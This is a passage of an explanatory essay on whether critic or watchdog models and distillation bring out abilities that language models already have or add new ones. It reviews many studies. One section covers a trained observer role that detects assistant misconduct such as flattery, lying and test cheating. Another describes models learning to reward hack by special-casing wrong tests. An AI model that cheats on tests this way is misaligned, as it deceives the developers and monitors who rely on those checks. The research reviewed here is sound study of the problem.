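| Teacher sees reference solution | 30.56% | 13 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Teacher sees step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The critique gave a share of correct answers 16.11 percentage points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy picked the best saved version separately for each method and measure, using the test problems themselves. With only 30 problems, this can inflate any method's score. They put the gap between GRPO and the distilled models at the end of training at roughly 8 points. The teacher also used the model's longer "thinking" mode while the student did not, which gave both distilled models an advantage over GRPO unrelated to feedback.

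The lead of the critique over the reference solution is free of that last problem, and Kara and Ersoy offer a plausible explanation for it. For each token in the student's solution, they computed

A_t = log π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here x is the problem, c is the extra text, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything the student wrote before it. The value is positive if the extra text makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. When the extra text was a reference solution, the values were negative almost everywhere, even in fully correct solutions. The reference used different notation and a different method, so the teacher gave the student's wording lower probability even at correct steps. With the step-by-step critique, correct steps had positive values and the strongly negative values were concentrated at the error.

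This effect depended on the critic copying out the correct steps. When it wrote only "This step is correct", the values for those steps turned negative again. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is a known mechanism by which language models continue a repeated passage the way it went the first time. If they are right, the positive values come largely from the teacher having the same words in its prompt, and the teacher need not have recognised that the steps were sound. The critic, which had a correct solution, made that judgement.

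The study is therefore weak evidence about what the small model could have corrected by itself. Its own weights supplied all the probabilities it learned from, but a much larger model found its errors and wrote the corrections. When the small model made no progress on a problem, the critic wrote a whole new solution, and the training signal was much like the one from the reference.

### How little the critique has to contain

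A hint can help even when it contains far less information. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on multi-step financial problems, such as working out the cash yield on an apartment building. When the model got a problem wrong, a frozen copy of it received the failed solution and the correct final answer. The copy found the first faulty step and wrote a short critique of it. The program then cut the solution off just before that step and let the model continue for 100 tokens. The copy, with the critique in its prompt, scored each of those tokens.

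This raised accuracy by 3.03 percentage points on a test of 238 hard problems. When Yu and Gorlla replaced every critique with the same sentence, "Your mistake is conceptual", the gain was 3.36 points. Critiques from a model with about six times as many parameters were no better than the ones the model wrote for itself. A model trained with a teacher that was given full reference solutions scored 70.42 per cent, compared with 72.19 per cent for the one trained on critiques.

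Yu and Gorlla conclude that a specific critique may be unnecessary once training targets the right place. Their data fit this conclusion, but a gain of three points on 238 problems is about seven problems, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the critique's content. To show that the place matters, they would also have to give the generic sentence at random points and find that it helped less.

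Jiang and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of text. Their teacher saw a "skill card", which named a useful principle, when to apply it and which mistakes to avoid, but left out the answer. They combined this distillation with GRPO. On five mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 45.52 per cent after GRPO alone and 50.37 per cent with the cards. When they shuffled the cards so that the teacher saw one for another problem, the model still scored 48.83 per cent, which kept about two-thirds of the gain. Jiang and colleagues accept that some of the gain may come from having any card at all, or from a general steadying effect of the extra loss.

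These results seem to conflict with those of Kara and Ersoy, who found that the form of the feedback made a clear difference. But Kara and Ersoy spread the teacher's scores over a whole solution, where badly matched text disturbs the correct steps, while Yu and Gorlla trained only on the 100 tokens after the cut. In both studies, training worked best when it changed the model's behaviour at the error without changing it elsewhere.

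The company's question about tests is much closer to "Your mistake is conceptual" than to a worked solution. If so little text is enough, the main model needed little instruction in how to do the task. The text still had to come at the right moment, which Yu and Gorlla's program found by giving a copy of the model the correct answer. A model working alone doesn't have that answer.

### When the student never produces the behaviour

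On-policy distillation has a weakness that bears on the question of prior capacity. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 unaided attempts. They then trained the model both on-policy and in the older way, using extra text drawn from comparing its attempts with a reference solution.

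On-policy distillation kept much of the benefit of the extra text on problems that the model already solved more than 60 per cent of the time. It beat the older form of distillation there, in which the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote, but lost its lead on harder problems. On problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation improved the student only marginally, although the teacher did much better on them, while the older form improved it substantially. Longer training didn't close the gap, and the pattern was the same on 100 fresh problems that the model had also failed 128 times.

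Hao and colleagues explain this by the order in which text is written. The teacher can only score what the student has written, so if the student never gets the first line of a new argument right, the teacher never scores a second line that follows from it. They tested this with invented facts, such as the name of a made-up person's coach, with answers 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. The older form learned answers of every length quickly, while the on-policy form learned them in order of length, from shortest to longest, and was still behind on the 32-token answers when training ended. This is expected if each part of an answer has to become likely before the next can be learned. A student that gets each token right half the time will write a 4-token answer correctly about once in 16 tries, but a 32-token answer only about once in four billion.

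The result gives a rough way to tell elicitation from teaching. If on-policy distillation instils a behaviour quickly, the student was probably producing most of it already. Training probably supplied something the student lacked if only training on the teacher's own answers works. The test is rough because 128 failures don't prove that a model is incapable: a model that is right one time in 100 will still fail 128 times in a row about 28 per cent of the time. The teacher's text came from reference solutions, so the teacher's success on these problems shows what the model can do with substantial help.

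Testing code is an easier case than a new proof. The company's main model only has to choose to start testing when the code is finished. The student reaches that moment in every session, so the teacher can score the choice every time, even if the student always chooses wrongly. However, Ye and colleagues save computation by comparing only the tokens the student considers most likely, so if the word that begins a test isn't among them, no term in the loss pulls the student towards it.

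Hao and colleagues propose localized context distillation as a remedy. The same model, under a separate prompt, finds the part of the student's work that needs revision. The teacher rewrites only that part, starting from the student's own text, and the student trains on the rewrite. The researchers report that the method outperforms the strongest alternatives by 2.65 per cent on programming problems, 5.65 per cent on mathematics and 7.46 per cent on a simulated household task. Because a copy of the model finds the faulty part, the method uses a watchdog, but only during training.

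### Training the checking itself

A model trained on corrected work may learn to make fewer of the errors that the critic used to catch without ever learning to check anything. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training the checker itself into the weights instead. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B, which can already act as an assistant, and trained the same weights to also act as an observer. A developer can stop the conversation at any point and ask the observer about the assistant, for instance whether it ran the code it claims to have run. The observer refers to the assistant in the third person, and its answers never enter the assistant's prompt.

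The researchers trained the observer in two stages. In the first, it learned from two kinds of examples. In some, it saw a user's request and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. In others, it saw a reply and had to explain it by working out which trait, such as speaking like a pirate, the researchers had secretly told the assistant to adopt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the observer for correctly predicting what the assistant would do, for example after a change to the prompt. The researchers checked these predictions against samples of the assistant's actual behaviour.

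Because both roles share one set of weights, training the observer could also alter the assistant. To prevent this, the researchers used on-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher, which kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original while the observer learned.

They tested the observer on kinds of misconduct that were not in its training, including flattery of the user, lies under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad transcript than to a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

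| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same weights | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another, more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant answers a follow-up question | 0.776 |
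| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the poor scores of the two larger models as evidence that sharing weights gives the observer access to information that the transcript lacks. They may be right, but the poor scores could have other causes. Both models also scored well below the outside model that had received no such training, so they may have been weak monitors to begin with, or the training may have made them worse. The observer's lead also shrinks when the methods reason before answering. In that mode, reinforcement learning raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823, about level with an outside model reading the transcript. The cheating test also had only 40 cases.

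Even so, the gap between 0.776 and 0.907 suggests that a model's weights can support much better reports on its conduct than the model gives when simply asked. Training improved the observer's answers to questions such as "has this been tested?", but a developer still has to ask, and the assistant then continues as if the observer had said nothing, so the observer is not yet a watchdog built into the main model.

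The attempt to hold the assistant steady did not fully succeed, but the side effect was welcome. After the training, every other method of catching the assistant's misconduct worked better on average, including methods unrelated to the observer.

### What else the training carries over

Distillation can also have harmful side effects. Ye and colleagues tested how well their models followed general instructions, which the distillation had not targeted. A small model's score fell from 67.3 to 65.4 per cent after the older form of distillation on Frozen Lake, but only to 66.7 after the on-policy form. These losses are small. A more troubling result is that a cue can affect the student even when developers remove both the cue and the behaviour it called for.

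ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, generated programs under a prompt that encouraged cheating, filtered out all the programs that cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the prompt removed. The model was GPT-4o-mini. As in Ghosh's experiment, each task included one wrong test, and cheating meant writing a special case to pass it. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and under that prompt it cheated 28 per cent of the time.

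To filter the training data, the program drew ten answers to each problem to find an honest one, and a language model then checked the answers for special cases. A researcher also inspected many by hand and removed two or three cheats the checker had missed. After training on the final 146 examples, the model cheated more often than before on new tasks of the same type. But when the researchers trained on honest answers and left the encouraging prompt in place, cheating went down.

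The filter works like a watchdog that can only pass or block answers. It removes the answers that cheat, but the rest still come from a model given a prompt that encouraged cheating. Training then teaches the student to give these answers, including the written reasoning, without that prompt. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them and 20 per cent pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the model considers adding a condition to get around the wrong test and then writes an honest program. The student learned to reason about the tests in this way without being prompted, and on new tasks this reasoning more often led to cheating.

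Another possible explanation is that the answers carry hidden statistical traces that only a model of the same kind would pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal to begin with. In every model, cheating ended higher than after training with the prompt left in, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation, although the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test more directly whether the reasoning is responsible, and the researchers agreed with commenters that this would be worth doing.

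The result comes from one type of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers also say that removing the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating and so taught the model to cheat when told to. Another commenter, on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, observed that the filter makes the training examples differ from the test, where nobody removes the cheats. These points make the result less surprising, but the rise in cheating still needs an explanation.

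Cutting the watchdog's question out of the software company's transcripts doesn't remove its influence, because the student trains on everything the main model wrote after reading it. If the question led the main model to think about which parts of the code might fail, the student may pick up that habit, which would be useful. If the watchdog had instead complained about failing tests, the transcripts might be full of reasoning about how to satisfy the watchdog, and a filter that checked only the finished code would miss this.

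The experiment also separates learning how to do something from doing it more often, which the company's transcripts cannot do because they are full of tests. None of the 146 training programs cheated, although some of the accompanying reasoning described how a cheat would work. GPT-4o-mini could already write cheating programs when prompted, and the training made it write them more often unprompted.

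## The case that the capacity was already there

The view that the starting model already had the capacity is most convincing when the watchdog contributes very little. Suppose the software company's watchdog is a copy of the main model, with no tools and no reference solutions. It gets the same instructions for every task, which are to read the record and name any important missing step in a few words.

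The pair's output then depends on the task, the shared weights, the fixed instructions and code, and the random draws the program uses to pick words. The company wrote the instructions before it knew the tasks, so they can't contain the solutions, and the random draws carry no information about refunds or tests. Any skill the pair shows must therefore come from the weights, which existed before anyone built the watchdog. Distillation doesn't add another model's knowledge either, because the two copies wrote everything in the transcripts except the task and the output of the programs they ran. On this view, distillation only trains the model to use its existing skill without a reminder.

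One objection is that a loop can do more than the thing inside it. A person can multiply on a calculator that only adds by repeatedly pressing the right keys, but the person supplies the procedure. The defender can reply that a language model, unlike the calculator, already reads its own output and continues from it, so the main model can write "has this been tested?" into its own record as easily as a copy can. That shows the main model can write the question, but not that it would do so at the right moment.

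Few published experiments meet these conditions, because the watchdog or critic was usually a stronger model or had the right answer. Chen's GPT-5.4 pair comes closest, but its small gain could be due to chance. Defenders therefore also rely on experiments that change a model's internal state or vary what it learns from.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does in a given situation. A bilingual person who speaks only one language at home is competent in both. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to small models that generate images.

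Park and colleagues trained models to draw shapes from a description of colour and size. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. With ordinary descriptions, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers then took copies saved during training and tried asking for a stronger blue than usual and, separately, adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal numbers. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps.

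Someone who tested a model at 7,000 steps with ordinary descriptions would have concluded, wrongly, that it couldn't draw small blue circles. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes the description and put it into copies saved earlier in training. The copies drew the right picture if they were saved after about the point when the other two methods began to work. The later training therefore seems to have mainly connected the description to an ability the model already had.

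Adding "blue" to the model's internal numbers can't have supplied the ability by itself, because the same addition failed before about 6,000 steps. The early failures also distinguish having a capacity from being able to learn it. The image models could learn to draw small blue circles from the start, just as the random network could learn to write English, but until about 6,000 steps no method got them to do it. The claim of prior capacity was therefore testable, and the tests refuted it for the early copies.

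The gap between competence and performance lasted much longer on photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, a model trained without pictures of women in hats still could not draw them from ordinary descriptions, although changing its internal numbers made it produce them.

Park and colleagues only hypothesise that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, and they acknowledge that their main findings come from simple artificial data. They also knew exactly which concept to add, and colour is much simpler than deciding how to test a payment page.

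### Adding a direction to a language model

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from that token and the text before it. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt. A direction is a list of numbers of the same length, which an engineer can add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

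Their method, Unlock, takes a direction from one model, the source, and uses it in another, the target:

1. The source gets a set of questions under two conditions, such as a prompt that asks for step-by-step working and a prompt that asks only for the answer. At each layer, the program records the activations at the last token of each prompt and usually averages the differences: v = (1/n) Σ [h_with(qᵢ) − h_without(qᵢ)]. Here n is the number of questions, and h_with(qᵢ) and h_without(qᵢ) are the activations for question qᵢ under the two prompts.
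2. The two models may have lists of different lengths, so the program fits a linear map from the source's activations to the target's and passes v through it.
3. While the target writes, the program replaces its activations h at every layer with h/‖h‖ + α · v/‖v‖, scaled back to the original length of h. The number α sets how strong the push is.

None of these steps changes the models' weights. The table shows results for step-by-step working on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. All the models are base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained.

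| Target | Source of the direction | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt plus direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 9.2% | 64.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.1% |

The Gemma results are good evidence that a direction taken from another model does not work by bringing that model's ability with it. The small Gemma solved only 13.3 per cent of the problems even with a step-by-step prompt, yet its direction raised the large Gemma from 3.0 to 60.1 per cent. The small model could not have passed on an ability to solve problems that it mostly failed. The large model's direction raised the small one's score by less than four points. The outcome therefore depended mainly on the target model's own weights, as one would expect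 given the argument from an identical watchdog.

The same table shows that the direction adds little to ordinary prompting. The models scored badly at first because the prompt asked for an answer without any working. The direction acted like a written reminder in these experiments, but a step-by-step prompt helped more in all four rows. On the harder MATH test, the direction raised Qwen1.5 7B's score only from 8.0 to 10.1 per cent, although the summary of the work gives the gain as 12.1.

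Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect of post-training, which would be a stronger result. This time every model had a step-by-step prompt, and the direction was the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. A direction from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised the 14-billion-parameter base model's score on AGIEval Math, a collection of exam questions, from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. The post-trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 per cent.

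The comparison with 67.8 makes the result of 71.3 look better than it is. The post-trained 4B model, which helped to supply the direction, scored 75.6 on the same test. A larger model would normally score higher than a smaller one, and on another of the four tests post-training reduced the larger model's score from 34.7 to 27.9, so something about the test conditions may have lowered the larger model's scores. The method was also tried in two versions, and 71.3 is the better score. The other version scored 64.1.

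The objection about the source is harder to answer here, because the source had been post-trained and was good at the task. A defender can reply that the direction can't contain the solution to any particular problem, because the program adds the same direction whatever the question. But the direction could still encode a general strategy that the 14B base model had never learned. Results from other models also suggest that one direction doesn't capture everything post-training does. Adding a direction raised Ministral 3B's score from 46.9 to at most 53.4 per cent, while post-training raised it to 68.7.

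Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that Unlock can bring out a dormant ability but can't introduce an absent one. This is partly true by definition, because they call an ability latent if prompts or directions can bring it out and absent if it requires training. They accept that their definitions are incomplete. Beyond the definitions, the Gemma experiment adds a comparison in which similar interventions worked in one model and failed in another.

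### Learning the form of reasoning

If a student model improves more than its training examples can explain, some of the ability was probably there before. *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) provides evidence of this kind. Lippmann and Yang examined 16,710 successful reasoning traces, the written working of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Nearly all contained phrases that mark a change of course, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". They then asked GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, to imitate this style.

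The researchers built four sets of 18,242 examples each from the same pool of questions and trained three models on them. One set contained R1's traces, and another contained GPT-4o's imitations. A third kept the imitations but replaced the final answers with wrong ones. A fourth had correct answers and no working. The table shows scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Student | Before training | R1's traces | GPT-4o's imitations | Imitations with wrong answers | Answers only |
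|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |

Examples with wrong final answers helped every student model, and on this test they helped more than correct answers without working. Lippmann and Yang changed only the final answer and left the reasoning before it correct, so this result doesn't show that the content of the examples hardly matters, and they explicitly do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Even that small change cut Llama's gain by more than half, from 27.8 points to 11.8. To test the effect of style alone, they would have to train on faulty reasoning written in the same style.

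A comparison between students and teacher supports the prior-capacity view better. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5 when told to write in the new style. Qwen2.5 32B also solved 5 before training, but solved 14 after learning from GPT-4o's imitations. Ministral went from 3 to 10. GPT-4o usually failed these problems, so the students can't have copied the ability to solve them from it. A natural explanation is that they already had much of the mathematics and began to use it better. Training also made them write much longer answers, which gave them more room to work.

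The students may have learned some mathematics as well as a style, because 18,242 worked problems are a lot of practice. GPT-4o also had up to five attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the known answer, so the examples were better than GPT-4o's usual work. Results on 30 problems are uncertain in any case.

A deeper objection is that the form is itself a skill. A model that writes "Let me check" and then checks its result has done something useful, and a model with a metacognitive gap leaves out this kind of step. If training supplied that habit, it supplied the capacity in dispute. A defender can answer that models can show such habits when prompted. GPT-4o had no special training in reasoning, yet with one prompt it wrote roughly as many of these phrases per trace as R1, and its score on MATH500 rose from 75.4 to 81.2 per cent. However, Lippmann and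 Yang do not report scores for the three students under that prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain the students could have made without training.

### Long reasoning from a thousand examples

People who argue over hidden abilities often disagree about what a failed attempt to bring one out shows. Long reasoning is a useful test case. Early prompts such as "Let's think step by step" improved models' scores but produced only short reasoning. Reasoning models try one possibility after another and use each dead end to rule out similar ones, sometimes over about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI showed this ability in o1 without publishing the method.

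Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to reproduce long reasoning and collected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, which they chose for difficulty, diversity and quality. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried to bring out long reasoning in a base model with just 20 long examples.

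Defenders of prior capacity take these small numbers as their main evidence. They argue that a thousand worked answers can't teach a model much mathematics, so training on them must bring out abilities the model already had from pre-training. Before such examples existed, no prompt had produced convincing long reasoning from models of this kind, and an observer might well have concluded that they weren't capable of it. Defenders infer that failing to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. By the same logic, if a future model shows some new behaviour unasked, developers might use its transcripts to bring out that behaviour in a much older model, which would mean the older model had the capacity for it all along.

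Ruthenis (2025) argues the opposite in *A Bear Case*, an essay on the limits of language models. He focuses on agency, which he thinks requires staying on target through a long and increasingly complex task. If language models had even a rudimentary form of it, he argues, it would have appeared in the simplest early-2023 set-up of AutoGPT, a scaffold that ran a language model in a loop towards a goal. He takes the need for ever more contrived scaffolds and ever more costly reinforcement learning as strong evidence that models have no agency to bring out. He also doubts that only a small piece is missing. Since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2, models have seemed to lack little more than the ability to recognise good ideas, but in his view that problem has not been easy to fix.

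Both sides can find support in the history of long reasoning. Sceptics about agency note that step-by-step prompts improved scores almost at once, so there were signs of the reasoning ability long before developers could bring it out in full. They add that no equally simple prompt made models better agents. Defenders reply that working through a few steps and searching at length are different abilities. They say the early gains were signs of only the first, and that anyone who waited for an early sign of the second would have missed that ability.

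The defenders are right that one failed method proves little, but their principle can't be tested if no failure ever counts against it. When several unrelated methods all fail, as they did on the early copies of Park and colleagues' image models, that is better evidence that the capacity is absent. Ruthenis's argument is also somewhat weaker than when he wrote it, because the model OpenAI described in 2026 could work alone for very long periods. But that model was trained differently, so it doesn't show that the models of early 2025 already had the same ability.

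The small size of the datasets understates the work involved, because somebody first had to obtain long traces worth learning from, and the student model had not written them itself. Du and colleagues found that other kinds of traces did not work as well as those of a reasoning model, which suggests that the examples taught more than a format. Defenders of the view that the capacity was already there can point to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on a base model, without any such traces. But as *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes, reinforcement learning needs significant computing power to work well on complex tasks. That training may draw out a capacity the base model already had or build a new one, and the amount of computing power it takes is not enough to show which.

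The software company is an easier case for the defender than long reasoning is. The main model wrote competent tests the first time it was cued, in a scaffold about as simple as AutoGPT, so it meets even Ruthenis's standard for agency. The company also didn't need traces from a stronger model.

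## The case that the watchdog or the training added something

The software company didn't need a stronger model, but its main model began testing without being asked only after the company had run a second copy alongside it and trained the main model on the resulting sessions. Critics of the prior-capacity view say that some part of this process supplied what the starting model lacked. The watchdog may know more than the main model. Even if the watchdog is a copy, its choices among the main model's attempts may add information. Training may combine existing abilities in a new way. Or the capacity may belong to the two models together, in which case distillation transfers it to the main model's weights rather than uncovering it there.

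### A watchdog that knows more

A watchdog can have knowledge that the main model lacks because it is a stronger model, or because it is given test results or a correct answer. These advantages often occur together, and separating them takes some care.

In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small main model, Qwen3-4B, up to ten attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy products. After each failed attempt, a watchdog read the record and wrote advice. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, turned the advice into an adapter, which is a small set of numbers. The program added these to the main model's weights before the next attempt, instead of putting the advice in the prompt.

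With one attempt and no advice, the main model succeeded on 18.8 per cent of the tasks. With a copy of itself as the watchdog, it succeeded on 49.0 per cent. Wen and colleagues also tried eleven other watchdogs from the Qwen, GPT, DeepSeek and GLM families, and success ranged from 50.4 to 56.0 per cent. All eleven did better than the copy, so using a different model seems to help. But a stronger watchdog did not always help more. GLM-5.1 gave the best result, 56.0 per cent, while its successor GLM-5.2 gave 52.4 per cent.

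The copy alone produced 30 of the 37 points gained with the best watchdog, which supports the case for prior capacity. But the copy also had extra information. The shop reported whether each attempt had succeeded, and the watchdog received the record of another task that a model had already solved. The hypernetwork was trained on thousands of successful sessions to turn advice into weights, and before that training it produced success rates near zero.

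Extra attempts also account for some of the gain. On a test of household tasks, Wen and colleagues started from a version of the main model already trained with reinforcement learning. Without advice, it succeeded on 75.8 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 86.1 per cent with nine. Advice added 8.5 points to the one-attempt result but only 2.6 to the nine-attempt result, for which the researchers also allowed fewer rounds of advice.

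The stronger model contributed more through training than through the advice it gave during the task. With Qwen-Plus as the watchdog, success in the shop was 50.4 per cent in one experiment and 59.8 per cent in another. The only difference seems to be that in the second, Qwen-Plus had also written the advice in the sessions that the hypernetwork learned from. If so, the gap of about nine points is a fair estimate of how much training on a stronger model's advice helped.

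*MapCoder-Lite* (Lee, Cho and Choi, 2025) comes closer to the software company's method. It starts from MapCoder, a system that divides the work on a competitive-programming problem among four roles: suggesting an algorithm, making a plan, writing the program and debugging it. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B in every role, the system solved 13.2 per cent of 106 problems from the xCodeEval benchmark, while the same model solved 18.9 per cent from a plain prompt.

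To make training data for planning and coding, Lee and colleagues had the small model attempt each problem. If its program failed the tests, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, read the whole record, decided which role was at fault and gave that role brief feedback. The role then tried again. If the new program passed every test, the researchers added the plan and the program to the training data but left out the feedback. Larger models wrote the examples for the other two roles. After training, the system solved 28.3 per cent of the problems, the same share as an untrained model twice the size.

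The clearest sign of added knowledge is in the choice of algorithm. In its own records, the small model too often recommended dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. Its descriptions of algorithms got worse when Lee and colleagues trained it on those records, but improved with training on the records of a 32-billion-parameter model. A copy of the small model could not have corrected this error by example, because its own examples contained the same error.

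The planning and coding results give this case more support. Before any debugging, the system solved 22.6 per cent of the problems when those two roles had trained on the small model's own corrected attempts, and 18.9 per cent when they had trained on larger models' work. The gap is only four problems, but it suggests that the small model could write useful plans and programs once it had feedback on which part to fix.

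Part of the overall gain has little to do with programming. The untrained system produced 29 answers in a format that the next role couldn't read, and the trained system produced none. If each of these made the system fail one problem, and those problems were no harder than the rest, then fixing the format alone would explain about a third of the improvement. A model that solves a problem but misplaces a tag has much less to learn than one that doesn't know the algorithm.

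### What selection can add

A watchdog that only passes or blocks attempts writes none of the text the student learns from, but its choices can still carry information. If it keeps one attempt out of every 16, identifying which one it kept takes four yes-or-no answers, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The formula for selection gives the same limit. Let Z be the share of attempts that the watchdog passes, so that

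q(y|x) = p(y|x) · a(y) / Z.

The pass rate a(y) is never more than 1, so selection can't raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of 1/Z. The KL divergence between the accepted and the original answers is the average of log₂(q/p) over the accepted ones, so it is at most log₂(1/Z) bits for each example the watchdog keeps. The table gives this bound for 1,000 independent examples.

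| Share of attempts kept | Most bits per kept example | Most bits from 1,000 examples | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 | 737 | about 1,700 |
| 1 in 16 | 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | about 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | about 30,000 | 1 trillion |

If the watchdog keeps one attempt in 16, the whole training set carries at most 4,000 bits from it, which is 500 bytes, or about 80 words of plain text. This part of the bound supports the defender, because a watchdog that only selects can't have passed on the contents of a programming manual. Any such knowledge in the examples must have come from the main model.

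The limit is often far above what the choices convey. If the watchdog always keeps the attempt that includes a test, 1,000 choices convey only one simple rule. A watchdog that misses the same errors as the main model may use its 4 bits to pick the most persuasive wrong answer. The limit also covers only the choice among attempts. It doesn't cover traces that a prompt leaves in the text, which can change the student even after filtering, or training that also uses the rejected attempts. If a program scores all 16 attempts right or wrong and the student learns from every score, the limit is 16 bits for each problem.

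A few bits of information can also make a large difference. The six-digit code that opens a safe contains only about 20. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that ended in a box. The trained model then boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers on other subjects. When the researchers put the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box", with the box written as a formatting command, before each training answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. The model could box an answer in both cases, but the examples alone left open when it should, and the sentence supplied that rule. The sentence's meaning can't account for the whole effect, however, because a neutral sentence that didn't mention a box raised the rate to 62.5 per cent. The researchers have no explanation for that result.

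If the watchdog is a copy of the main model, its verdicts come from the same weights as the attempts, so a defender can say that selection adds nothing new to the weights. Critics reply that the main model did not use this information when it wrote. Before training, it could tell a good attempt from a bad one when prompted to judge, but it produced the good one only once in 16 tries. Training on the chosen attempts makes the knowledge available for writing. Both descriptions are accurate, and the bound can't be used to choose between them, because it counts bits that are new to the main model's output, wherever they came from. The defender can't make this argument when tests or known answers select the attempts, as in *MapCoder-Lite*.

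Selection doesn't always add much. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, tested STaR, a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own correct answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on Countdown puzzles, in which it had to combine three given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its score on puzzles with four to six numbers rose only from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent, and its average over six kinds of task fell from 27.3 to 20.4.

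### Old parts in a new order

Some critics of the prior-capacity view accept that the main model already had every part of the behaviour, but argue that it lacked the arrangement, much as a dictionary contains nearly every word of a novel without containing the novel. Sprague and colleagues' main experiment tests this idea directly by building a new behaviour out of pieces the model already had.

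They wanted the model to check its answer and try again if the answer was wrong. They made the training examples in four steps:

1. The model attempts each puzzle 16 times under each of four prompts, which gives 64 attempts.
2. A further prompt asks the same model to assess each attempt, four times over. The program keeps only the assessments whose verdict matches the known answer.
3. The program puts several attempts and their assessments in a row, right and wrong ones mixed, and always ends with a right one.
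4. It joins them with phrases such as "Let me reconsider" and marks where each attempt and each assessment begins and ends.

The result reads as if a model made a mistake, noticed it and started again, although the model never wrote any such sequence as a whole. Sprague and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these examples and then gave it reinforcement learning on 1,000 further puzzles. The table shows scores, in per cent, for this method and for other ways of preparing the same model. Countdown scores are for the harder puzzles with four to six numbers.

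| Preparation | Countdown, before reinforcement learning | Countdown, after | Six-task average, before | Six-task average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 15.8 | 27.3 | 31.9 |
| Own correct answers (STaR) | 2.6 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 30.2 |
| Own attempts and checks, rearranged | 2.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Traces from DeepSeek's R1 | 11.7 | 21.2 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

The rearranged examples hardly improved the score by themselves, but they made the later reinforcement learning much more effective. After that training, the model scored higher on Countdown than the model that had learned from R1, and about the same on average. The most useful comparison here is with STaR, which also used the model's own text and the known answers but, unlike the rearranged examples, didn't show the model how to go from a wrong attempt to a new one.

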